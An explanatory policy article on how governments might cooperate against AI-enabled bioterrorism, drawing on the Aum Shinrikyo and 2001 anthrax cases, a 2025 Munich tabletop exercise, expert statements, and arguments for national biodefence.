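# Government cooperation against AI-enabled bioterrorism, and what self-improving AI changes

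## Background: biological attacks, AI systems and the agencies responsible

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or plants in order to coerce a government or a population for political or social ends. This closely follows the definition in *Bioterrorism*, by the international police organisation INTERPOL. AI-enabled bioterrorism is a deliberate biological attack by a non-state group or individual who used artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare it. The likelihood of such an attack is disputed. In a Financial Times report of September 2026, published by The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk AI poses in biology, and that scientists and policymakers were unprepared.

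Preventing an attack of this kind is hard for governments because no single office has all the relevant information. AI companies know what people ask their models, police and intelligence services know who is dangerous, and doctors see the first patients. Any of the three may be in a different country from the others.

### What separates terrorism from other biological dangers

State biological weapons programmes differ from terrorism in scale and in law. During the Second World War, the US programme employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one about 3,000, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. States are also subject to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975 but has no inspection body,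 while terrorists are subject to criminal law.

Accidents and natural outbreaks, unlike attacks, involve no intent to harm. Specialists distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure or release in legitimate research, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate or unauthorised acts (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). In a 2002 resolution, the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), similarly distinguished natural occurrence, accidental release and deliberate use.

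These categories are of limited help on the first day of an outbreak. WHO's *Deliberate events* warns that the cause may be unclear when the response begins and may never become certain. Whatever the cause, responders start with much the same medical work. They find the patients, identify the disease, treat people and stop the spread. A deliberate attack also requires a criminal investigation, which WHO has no mandate to lead.

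### The two kinds of AI model

A general-purpose model is an AI system, such as Claude or GPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in many fields. It would mostly contribute to an attack by giving advice. It can gather scattered scientific information, explain it to someone without the training, help plan a project and suggest why something went wrong. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, splitting a goal into steps and carrying out some of them itself.

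A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns from biological data and predicts or proposes proteins or genetic sequences. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford and Nvidia announced in February 2025, learned from more than 128,000 genomes and can estimate whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is likely to cause disease. CSIS warns that later tools of this type could help someone make a new biological agent, or one more harmful than those found in nature.

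That worry goes beyond the published evidence. Scientists have used AI models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then made and confirmed. They stress that a designed sequence still has to be turned into an organism, and that the organism may not be dangerous.

Steph Guerra (2026), a biologist who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, sorts the dangers by what an attacker gains. The first is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, such as an internet search. An attacker might also get help evading controls on dangerous materials, or creating something with no natural counterpart. The main concern with general-purpose models is uplift, on which studies so far conflict. With design tools, it is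 the creation of something new. A novice can question a chatbot, but a design tool is of little use to someone who cannot judge its output.

General-purpose models and biological design tools also reach the public by different routes. A small number of companies make the most capable general-purpose models, and most users reach them through accounts that the company can monitor or close. Design tools come from researchers around the world. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and more than four in five of the 57 it examined closely had at least one open-source component. Some developers of both kinds also publish the trained parameters. Anyone can run or alter such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A government that wants safeguards on chatbots can therefore contact a few companies, but it has no comparable list of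 developers to contact about design tools.

Automated AI research is the use of AI to design, test and train other AI systems. At one end of the range, an assistant writes code or runs a test for a researcher, who decides what to try next and whether the result is worth keeping. At the other end, the system chooses the experiment, runs it, judges the outcome and trains a successor, which is better at research and does the next round itself. Self-improving AI, or recursive self-improvement, refers to movement towards that second end, as AI makes its successors better at research and people direct less and less of the work. This movement is hard to judge from the share of the work that AI does, because a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code is still using it as an assistant if nothing proceeds without a human decision. The distinction matters to governments because it affects how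 long an assessment of a model's abilities stays accurate.

### Aum Shinrikyo, 1993 to 1995

People who work on AI and biological risk often cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a precedent. The staff statement in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reported that the cult had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets, and described how it recruited scientists to develop chemical and biological weapons.

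In the last days of June 1993, people living near the cult's headquarters in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, began to complain of a foul smell. It came from an attempt to start an anthrax epidemic. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) reconstructed the authorities' response in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. The local environmental health office registered 41 complaints on 30 June and 118 the next day, but the cult refused to let its officials inspect the building. The officials took samples from outside, refrigerated fluid from the site, and looked over the premises two weeks later, after the cult had moved out. The attempt failed, and a later survey of 39 local medical facilities found no cases. The public learned of it in May 1996, when the cult's founder appeared in court, and no laboratory tested the stored fluid for microbes until 1999.

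The only office with physical evidence of a biological attack was a local authority that was dealing with a nuisance and had no reason to suspect weapons. The police suspected the cult of abductions but lacked strong evidence and had not restricted its activities.

The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, a chemical rather than a biological weapon. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. In *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency counts eight people killed in Matsumoto, and 13 killed and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. More recent accounts put the Tokyo death toll at 14.

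By the time of the second attack, the police had evidence linking the cult to sarin. Kakimi Takashi, who then headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency, published his account in 2025 as *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, which the news site Nippon.com reviewed. In the summer of 1994, one regional force was investigating the Matsumoto attack and at first suspected an innocent resident, while another found a mention of sarin in a cult newsletter. On 16 November, the agency's laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from near a cult facility.

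The police eventually set a raid for 22 March 1995, four months later. Commanders feared for their officers' lives, and needed protective clothing from the defence ministry's predecessor and advice from prosecutors. Only three regional forces had jurisdiction over the cult. The agency wanted to send in Tokyo's investigators, but no case against the cult had arisen in Tokyo until February 1995, when members kidnapped a man there who then died. The cult attacked two days before the planned raid. It may have been warned, since six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police.

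The Los Angeles Times' *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001) reported that Japan's police, military and security agencies pooled their resources only after the attack. A senior US law enforcement official told the Senate staff that the cult had not been on American agencies' "radar screen", although it had been buying sensitive technology in the United States.

It is less clear what the cult's biological failure proves. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be much harder than many claimed, since a group with money, staff and motivation could not manage it. CSIS finds the same events more worrying, because the cult had fewer than two dozen technical members yet completed many of the steps for which states had employed thousands. Both readings fit the facts, but they differ on whether expert advice could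 have supplied what the cult lacked. The current argument about AI depends largely on the answer.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and members of Congress. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died, according to *Bioterrorism* (2003), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Which agency learns of an attack first depends on whether the attacker wants it known. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* (Butler, Cohen and colleagues, 2002), a joint article by staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), distinguishes overt attacks from covert ones. The police usually hear first of an overt attack, because the attacker announces it or it is obviously an attack. A covert attack looks like a natural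 outbreak, and health officials may investigate for some time before anyone suspects a crime. When a religious cult contaminated restaurant food in Oregon in the 1980s, investigators thought the outbreak was natural until the cult's leader accused his followers of causing it.

The 2001 anthrax letters caused a disease outbreak that was also a crime. A doctor in Florida suspected anthrax in a patient, and a state laboratory confirmed it (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002, *Anthrax Bioterrorism*). According to the National Academies' timeline, the case reached the CDC on 4 October. Health officials led the response because the infection could still have been natural, but they brought in the police early because the disease was so rare and the attacks of 11 September were so recent. A second suspected case in Florida suggested that the infections were deliberate. On 15 October, a threatening letter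 containing spores arrived at a Senate office building. The building became a crime scene, and health officials there moved into a supporting role.

Public health and law enforcement investigators were poorly equipped to communicate with each other. Few public health investigators had a secure telephone or fax line, most had never needed a security clearance, and many did not know how to handle a sample so that a court would accept it. Accounts differ on how badly this hurt the response. The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble* reported complaints from CDC officials, who had a grievance, that the FBI excluded them and never let them examine the letters. Butler and colleagues, who had an interest in showing that the agencies worked well together, describe joint interviews of patients and a CDC doctor at the FBI from 12 October. The two accounts are compatible, since the CDC could have a doctor at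 the FBI and still not be allowed to examine the letters. GAO, which had less at stake, reported that the CDC supported local responders well but by its own admission was not fully prepared to manage the federal health response. The CDC afterwards created a permanent FBI liaison post.

The FBI took seven years to name a culprit, a researcher who had worked on biological defence for the US Army and who died before the inquiry ended. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) reported that two independent reviews doubted the genetic evidence was conclusive. The second, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), judged the genetic tests generally sound but found that the FBI had no overall framework for standardising them. If the FBI was right, the letters were sent by a trained insider who would not have needed a chatbot's help.

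### Who does what now

Neither case involved an office that tests AI, because none existed. The table lists the main bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and the international organisations that link them.

| Task | Body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Tests AI models for security risks, including biological ones; part of the Commerce Department; the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 |
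| | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests advanced models and researches safeguards; the AI Safety Institute until 2025 |
| | EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act; part of the European Commission |
| Intelligence and police | FBI, US | Assesses threats and investigates attacks |
| | MI5, UK | Gathers intelligence on threats inside Britain; leaves arrests to the police |
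| | INTERPOL | Trains police, shares data and supports inquiries through its Bioterrorism Prevention Unit |
| Public health | CDC, US | Tracks disease, supports state health departments and laboratories |
| | UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Detects and responds to outbreaks and other health threats |
| | WHO | Coordinates the international health response |
| Export control and diplomacy | Bureau of Industry and Security, US; Export Control Joint Unit, UK | License exports of listed biological materials and equipment |
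| | State Department, US; Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, UK | Negotiate with other governments, including at BWC meetings |

The AI testers are the newest of these agencies, and two of the three, CAISI and UK AISI, have the weakest powers. They depend on companies' cooperation and cannot forbid the release of a model. The third, the EU AI Office, works under a law that lets the Commission demand information and impose fines. In 2025 CSIS urged CAISI to test design tools as well as chatbots, with help from a taskforce of other US agencies and from counterpart institutes abroad, and warned that proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI's work. More money would not remove the basic difficulty that Guerra described to the Financial Times. Testers cannot watch someone actually build a biological weapon, so they have to infer the danger from safer exercises.

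The people best placed to notice an attacker who is using AI work for the AI companies, so they do not appear in the table. Google DeepMind, for instance, has a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models. Like the ward office in Kameido, the team may have the first piece of evidence but not the intelligence that would show what it means.

### Why executive agencies lead

Nearly every national body in the table belongs to the executive branch. Legislatures and courts also matter, but they tend to act later. In both historical cases, the US Congress held an inquiry afterwards. Courts judge particular people on evidence that both sides can contest, after an attack has happened or failed.

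Secrecy is part of the reason. A warning about a terrorist group may expose an informant, and a detailed account of what a model can do may be dangerous. Executive agencies usually have cleared staff and secure lines for such material, although the health investigators of 2001 had no secure telephone. A parliament can brief a small committee in private, but it cannot debate the matter openly without revealing the secret.

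A biological attack can also require agencies to act faster than legislatures or courts can. During the anthrax attacks, some local health departments had to open clinics for preventive treatment in less than 24 hours. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement: The Constitutional Challenge* explains that health officials in the United States can investigate a threat without the warrants that the police need. But if the police rely on health information that fails the standards of criminal procedure, courts can exclude it along with the rest of their evidence. Executive authority allows a fast response but doesn't guarantee one. In Japan, four months passed between the sarin finding and the planned raid, and almost all of that time was spent within the executive.

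The executive branch traditionally handles relations with other countries under most constitutions. Ministers and officials negotiate, intelligence services exchange warnings with each other, and WHO sends experts when the affected state asks for them. Legislatures approve funding, and the US Senate consents to treaties, but much of the daily cooperation between agencies is based on arrangements that no legislature has voted on. Governments can therefore set up this cooperation quickly, but their successors can easily abandon it.

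## The case for governments acting together

Scientists, former officials and research institutes in several countries, including the United States, China and Russia, want something firmer than informal cooperation between agencies. Their argument has four premises. A contagious agent released in one country harms others. AI models, laboratory materials and people cross borders, so an attacker can choose the country with the weakest safeguards. No single government or company sees a whole plot. Governments cannot build channels for warnings and help during a crisis, so they have to set them up beforehand. If all of this is true, no country can protect itself alone, and governments should agree on common safeguards and standing contacts in advance. Different advocates stress different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

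### Diseases that cross borders

More than 35 experts signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The statement describes one especially damaging scenario in which a skilled attacker uses AI tools to design and release an agent far more dangerous than anything in nature, with effects as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic or much worse. Because such a disease could cross borders, a government in Lisbon or Nairobi has a direct interest in how carefully a company on another continent checks its customers.

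That interest shrinks when the agent does not pass from person to person. Anthrax generally does not, and everyone who fell ill after the 2001 letters was in the United States. Other governments had reason to check their own post, but not to fear an epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and leaves anthrax and state programmes to separate analysis. It identifies three technical barriers that make such an attack very unlikely at present. The case for joint action is therefore strongest for an event that would have enormous consequences but that GovAI currently considers unlikely.

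Some advocates accept this limit. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) covers only outcomes that could have a global impact. ("AIxBio" is a common shorthand for AI combined with biology.) It includes harm to plants and animals, and a livestock disease can cross a border without infecting people. Specialists at a March 2026 workshop also discussed threats to livestock and the world's food supply, according to a Pacific Forum policy brief.

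The danger of contagion would justify cooperation even if AI did not add to it. The chief executive of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, says in Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that from a public health perspective it may not matter whether a pathogen is man-made. Joint disease surveillance and shared vaccine stocks also help in natural outbreaks. Joint testing of AI models does not, so the case for it also depends on the other premises.

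### The least guarded country

Economists have a name for a defence that is only as good as its poorest part. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying round island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own plot. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, whatever the height of the rest. Hirshleifer called protection of this kind a weakest-link public good. If x1 to xn are the efforts of n countries, the protection P that they all enjoy is:

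P = min(x1, x2, …, xn)

For many other public goods, the contributions add up, so that P = x1 + x2 + … + xn. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, and each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. That temptation is weaker with a sea wall, because an owner who builds low floods their own land along with everybody else's. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour, so each owner waits for assurance that the others will build. The wall can end up high all the way round or low all the way round, and in either case no owner has a reason to change their stretch alone. An agreement helps by giving everyone the confidence to build high.

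Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. Eradicating smallpox depended on the countries least able to stop the disease, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Suppose three countries make efforts of 8, 8 and 2 on some scale. All three have protection of 2, the level of the weakest effort. If the first country spends more at home and reaches 10, everyone's protection stays at 2, but if it helps the third country rise from 2 to 5, all three have protection of 5. A rich state can therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a poor state's safeguards.

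AI scientists from China and the West made a similar point at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in London in April 2026. Their statement, which Tsinghua University's AIR institute published in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), describes defences as "unevenly deployed across jurisdictions". The scientists ask governments to pay particular attention to regions where gaps in biosecurity create shared vulnerabilities.

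Unlike floodwater, which flows over the lowest stretch of a wall automatically, an attacker has to find the weak point. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies sell a sensitive product and 95 of them check their customers. A buyer who picks a company at random has a 95% chance of being checked, but one who can find the other five avoids checks entirely. If four of those five start checking, the random buyer's chance of being checked rises to 99%, while the informed buyer can still go to the one that remains.

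How much the suppliers that don't run checks matter therefore depends on what attackers know. If half of all hostile buyers knew where to go and the rest chose at random, 47.5% of them would face a check, compared with 95% if they all chose at random and none if they all knew. The example also doesn't prove that the problem is international, because if all five companies are in one country, that country can pass a law requiring checks. Foreign governments need to be involved when the suppliers that don't run checks are abroad and importing countries cannot stop the goods at the border.

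The historical evidence is mixed on whether attackers seek out countries with weak rules. Aum Shinrikyo bought technology in the United States, but it made and used its weapons in Japan. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case worked in an American government laboratory. Operating abroad costs money and can attract attention, and a small group may not know which country's rules are weakest. States have bigger purchasing networks. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) reports that Australia concluded that inconsistent and uncoordinated export controls had partly enabled Iraq's use of chemical weapons in 1984. Australia responded by convening what became the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on exports that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

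AI models fit the weakest-link account better than laboratory equipment does, because a user can access them without travelling or importing anything. An open-weight biological model published in one country is soon available in every other. The Pacific Forum brief therefore argues that the United States and China share an interest in jointly managing the risks of openly released models.

Some defences follow the opposite rule, which Hirshleifer called best-shot: P = max(x1, x2, …, xn). The world needs only one country to develop a good vaccine, provided that the country shares it. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and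 Anthropic, mostly as computing credits and access to models. Britain could start without a treaty, but other countries will need some arrangement with it to benefit.

### Plots that no one sees whole

In July 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in Nigeria, had used AI tools from five companies. The Irish Times lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, SpaceXAI's Grok and DeepSeek's tools. The militants used AI for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. None of the uses the newspaper describes involved biology.

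The case matters here because the evidence was scattered across five companies, each of which could see, at most, what people asked its own product. Four are American and one is Chinese, so neither government could easily have obtained all the records. It is harder to say whether anyone would have recognised the pattern in the combined records, and the same doubt applies to any scheme for pooling warnings.

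Companies may also be the first to know that a model has become dangerous. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) begins with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict public access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A developer that tests its own model is likely to discover such an ability before any government does, and foreign governments may learn of it last.

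But evidence is often scattered within a single country. Before the Tokyo subway attack, the most important clues and the obstacles to acting on them were all in Japan, so a foreign liaison office would have made little difference. Sometimes governments also have very little to share, since a company that publishes an open-weight model generally cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. Scattered evidence is a good reason for governments to connect their own agencies with AI companies, but it justifies international channels only when some of the evidence is abroad, as it was with Boko Haram.

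### Channels before a crisis

Gavi's chief executive took charge shortly before the mpox emergency of 2024 and had served in Pakistan's cabinet during the COVID-19 pandemic. She concludes from both that a broad international response can be timely only if the participants have rehearsed it in regular exercises. She asks for a joint planning mechanism that researchers, funders, regulators and vaccine manufacturers would test regularly. Gavi depends on donors and has an obvious interest in such spending, but she is drawing on experience of two emergencies.

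AI scientists have applied the same reasoning to their own field. At an earlier meeting in the series later held in London, participants proposed "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). These would be agreements and global authorities for coordinating on risks from AI in general.

Governments can sometimes build channels during a crisis, but improvised channels tend to be slow, and delay is especially harmful when a disease is spreading. During the anthrax attacks, the CDC and the FBI began working together within days, but they had trouble communicating even though they belong to the same government. The Australia Group was also formed after the attacks that prompted it, so it could only make later weapons programmes harder to supply.

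Channels set up in advance can also close, so they may not be open when they are needed. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that the US government had blocked American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models for safety testing, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026. This happened even though Britain and the United States are close allies with long experience of sharing secrets.

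### The Munich exercise of 2025

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, presented 14 senior figures with a fictional attack. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise and the discussion.

In the scenario, an extremist group with money, trained scientists and apocalyptic aims uses biological design tools to engineer a virus and releases it in the fictional country of Ankovia. By 15 July 2026 there are 54,712 cases and the virus has reached 13 countries. Four weeks later cases have doubled about every ten days, to 363,333, and investigators have identified the group. By August 2027 more than 850 million people have caught the disease and 60 million have died. The participants then acted as an international commission of inquiry and considered how to prevent another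 such attack.

They included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison; Jane Halton, who chairs the vaccine coalition CEPI; and two people from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. Xiao Qian came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Brian Tse from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China and Singapore. Judging by their listed affiliations, only one of the 14, the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, held a post in a government or a military.

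The exercise was a discussion in which nobody had to issue a warning, close a border or divide up a supply of vaccine, so it did not show coordination breaking down, as a full drill might. The participants agreed that existing security arrangements were not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats. They thought the BWC and WHO lacked the technical expertise and flexibility to keep up with AI, and that UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, had the same structural problem. They also saw a need for an official international forum to assess the risks. It could analyse particular threats and discuss "red lines", meaning levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate action.

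None of the participants favoured waiting to see what happened, but they were cautious about how much governments should do jointly. There was little support for entirely new regimes. Participants were sharply divided over punitive measures, and some doubted that states could ever agree on how to enforce them. Many thought that financial and regulatory incentives could work especially well at the national level, where governments have more influence over laboratories and companies. They found managed access the most promising measure, which gives powerful design tools only to users who can show a legitimate purpose. The participants' preference for national measures carries more weight because supporters of international action organised the event.

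Severance and colleagues make four recommendations, which they present as their own and not necessarily the participants'. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards, and more governments to establish AI safety and security institutes with biology in their remit. They also urge scientists and security agencies to use AI for disease surveillance, vaccine development and the detection of weapons programmes. The remaining recommendation is the only one that is international by definition. It asks international partners to develop and spread good practice through a global platform, such as the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself established.

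A discussion like the Munich exercise can show whether experienced people find a threat believable and know who would be in charge. The participants found the story plausible but could not identify a suitable forum. The exercise cannot establish how likely such an attack is, because the organisers decided in advance that it would succeed. The death toll also depends on their assumptions, including a 400-day wait for a vaccine. Nor can the exercise show how many lives an international forum would save, because no second group worked through the same events with one in place.

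### What the advocates ask for

INHR, a US-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva, published its recommendations in December 2025. They came out of a dialogue, mainly about military AI, between INHR and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre in China, St Petersburg State University in Russia, and organisations from Britain, Poland, Switzerland and India.

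Four of the 20 recommendations come under the heading of international cooperation:

- Strengthen the norm against biological weapons, and consider giving BWC members a source of scientific advice on AI.
- Hold talks on possible international agreements and institutions.
- Name one national agency as the official technical contact for other governments.
- Set up permanent arrangements for sharing information about threats.

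The other 16 mostly concern what governments should do at home, such as testing models, training specialists and adopting rules for synthesis screening. Governments are often asked only to "explore" or "consider" a measure. A national contact point is the most modest of the international requests and perhaps the most useful, since it would cost little and foreign officials would know whom to call.

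The London statement is more urgent. Its signatories say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They consider AI-enabled cyberattacks a more immediate danger than biological misuse. For biology, they ask the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, and they want only vetted users to have access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets until wider defences mature. They treat international coordination on mandatory synthesis screening as an immediate priority. The weakest-link argument applies most directly to this screening, although its strength depends on whether common rules are achievable.

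NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* asks governments and private donors to invest in safeguards for biological AI tools. It also asks life-science funders to reward responsible development, and governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. NTI and Concordia AI have since launched a working group for organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test the biological capabilities of AI.

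NTI has also issued a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association after a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. NTI reports that the first of the statement's seven requests is closer cooperation to prevent non-state groups from misusing biotechnology, and that another is mandatory screening of synthesis orders and customers. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* (2024) had already proposed that Washington and Beijing begin their AI talks with tools that neither wants terrorists to have.

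These appeals show that specialists from rival countries can agree on a list of priorities, but the appeals are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who helped found the dialogues that produced the London statement, also signed NTI's statement. Brian Tse signed NTI's statement and took part in the Munich exercise, and his organisation endorsed the INHR recommendations. None of the documents commits a government to anything. INHR's working group members took part as individuals, and the Beijing dialogue was "Track II", meaning that its participants did not officially represent their governments.

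## The case for national defences and small coalitions first

Appeals for joint action have so far led to expert statements but no government commitments, and some specialists expect this to continue. They think a government that fears a biological attack should first strengthen its own defences and work with a few trusted partners, because a broad agreement is unlikely and a rival might exploit the negotiations. Better surveillance and faster vaccines protect people whoever the attacker is and whether or not AI helped. A government can also start on them without anyone else's consent.

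### Lewis's case against a new agreement

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on the subject as disconnected from reality. He thinks an agreement would need a small number of parties that all perceive the same threat and agree that it needs action.

Nuclear arms control met the first condition because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nothing similar has happened with AI and biology. The COVID-19 pandemic frightened governments but did not give them a common view of the danger, and they still dispute how the pandemic began.

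On the second condition, Lewis sees no sign that China or Russia wants a serious discussion of AI's risks with the United States. China has voiced concern about AI as a weapon, but he thinks it believes it can manage the danger without pausing development. This evidence bears more on AI in general than on terrorism. A government that refuses to slow its AI companies might still agree to check who buys synthetic DNA, since doing so would put it at little disadvantage in a race with a rival. Pacific Forum suggests that openly released biological models could push rivals to cooperate because such models endanger every state. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw the speech as an opening for the BWC.

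The third condition rules out the United Nations as a starting point, since each additional party makes agreement harder. Lewis also opposes letting company executives take part as equals of states. A deal between the United States and China would have the fewest members, but he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to join. He distrusts China's motives but accepts that an agreement without it would have limited value.

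He warns that China might negotiate in order to slow American progress. In past talks on conventional arms, he writes, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A ceiling on computing power for training AI models could work the same way, because it would bind only the country whose companies had enough chips to reach it. The risk is smaller in talks about a list of emergency contacts or a common standard for checking DNA orders, which give neither side much chance to hold the other back.

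Verification is a further obstacle, because the equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses. Lewis recalls that earlier efforts at control even considered restricting breweries. He also argues that remote evidence can be badly misleading, citing the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link it to biological weapons. American officials said at the time that the plant made an ingredient of a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, but the case still supports his point about remote evidence.

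Lewis also doubts that biological weapons are as useful to an attacker as people fear. He calls them "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. He argues that AI may help someone design a more sophisticated weapon but would leave those difficulties and disincentives unchanged.

The historical record only partly supports him. He counts two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car. The first was a cult's food poisoning attack in Oregon, but the second, the Tokyo subway attack, was chemical. He omits the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack fits his view that such weapons are hard to use, but it also suggests that they are harder to create than he allows. The fear of infecting one's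 own side restrains a government with a population to protect more than it restrains a group that hopes for the end of the world. Whether AI eases the practical difficulties is an empirical question.

Lewis would supplement existing agreements such as the BWC, so he does not reject all diplomacy. His argument is strongest against a general treaty that limits AI development. It is much weaker against narrow arrangements among a few governments, such as the Australia Group, which works without a treaty. These arrangements meet his own third condition.

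### Defences against any outbreak

Two American groups published plans in the summer of 2026 for reducing the harm an attack could do. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2026), in an update to *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, made AI the sixteenth technology on its list of priorities for national investment. The commission is a privately funded body of former senior policymakers from both main parties, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. The other plan, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers everything from testing AI models to supplying medicines. It comes from a Harvard group led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser.

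Both plans rely on early detection. Most tests look for one known disease, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so it can reveal an organism nobody was looking for. The Harvard group wants a nationwide monitoring system that includes this method, with a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically. The Commission would add AI that searches for unusual patterns across data on people, animals, plants and the environment.

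After the alarm, doctors need a diagnostic test, and then drugs and vaccines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend prototype vaccines for the virus families that pose the greatest epidemic or security risk, and permanent clinical trial teams in major hospitals. They also recommend a reserve of private laboratories and factories, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. They write that the government currently stockpiles finished drugs but does not maintain the capacity to make new ones quickly. Protective equipment is the simplest item in the programme, and a good mask protects a nurse from an airborne disease even before anyone has identified it.

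A government can buy all of this without first deciding how much AI adds to the danger, because the risk of natural pandemics would justify much of the cost. The Harvard group cites at least 7 million reported deaths from COVID-19 and an International Monetary Fund estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output.

Preparing for familiar diseases may also protect against much of the danger from AI. A bioengineering researcher writing in the national security publication War on the Rocks argues that the cornerstone of defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. According to the article, current AI tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent one from nothing. Its main evidence is a Stanford project that used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Only about 5% of the designs were viable, and all of those were at least 92% identical to a known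 virus. The researcher also doubts that restraint by the leading AI companies would prevent biological threats, because the most important design tools are specialised ones that cost far less to develop than those companies' models.

This evidence comes from early tools and from viruses that do not infect people, and the researcher expects success rates to rise. The article also accepts that existing medicines may not work against a new virus, even if it closely resembles a known one. Preparation therefore has to include ways to make new medicines quickly. In *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon*, Coller (2026) argues for mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. A manufacturer can change the instructions and keep most of the production process.

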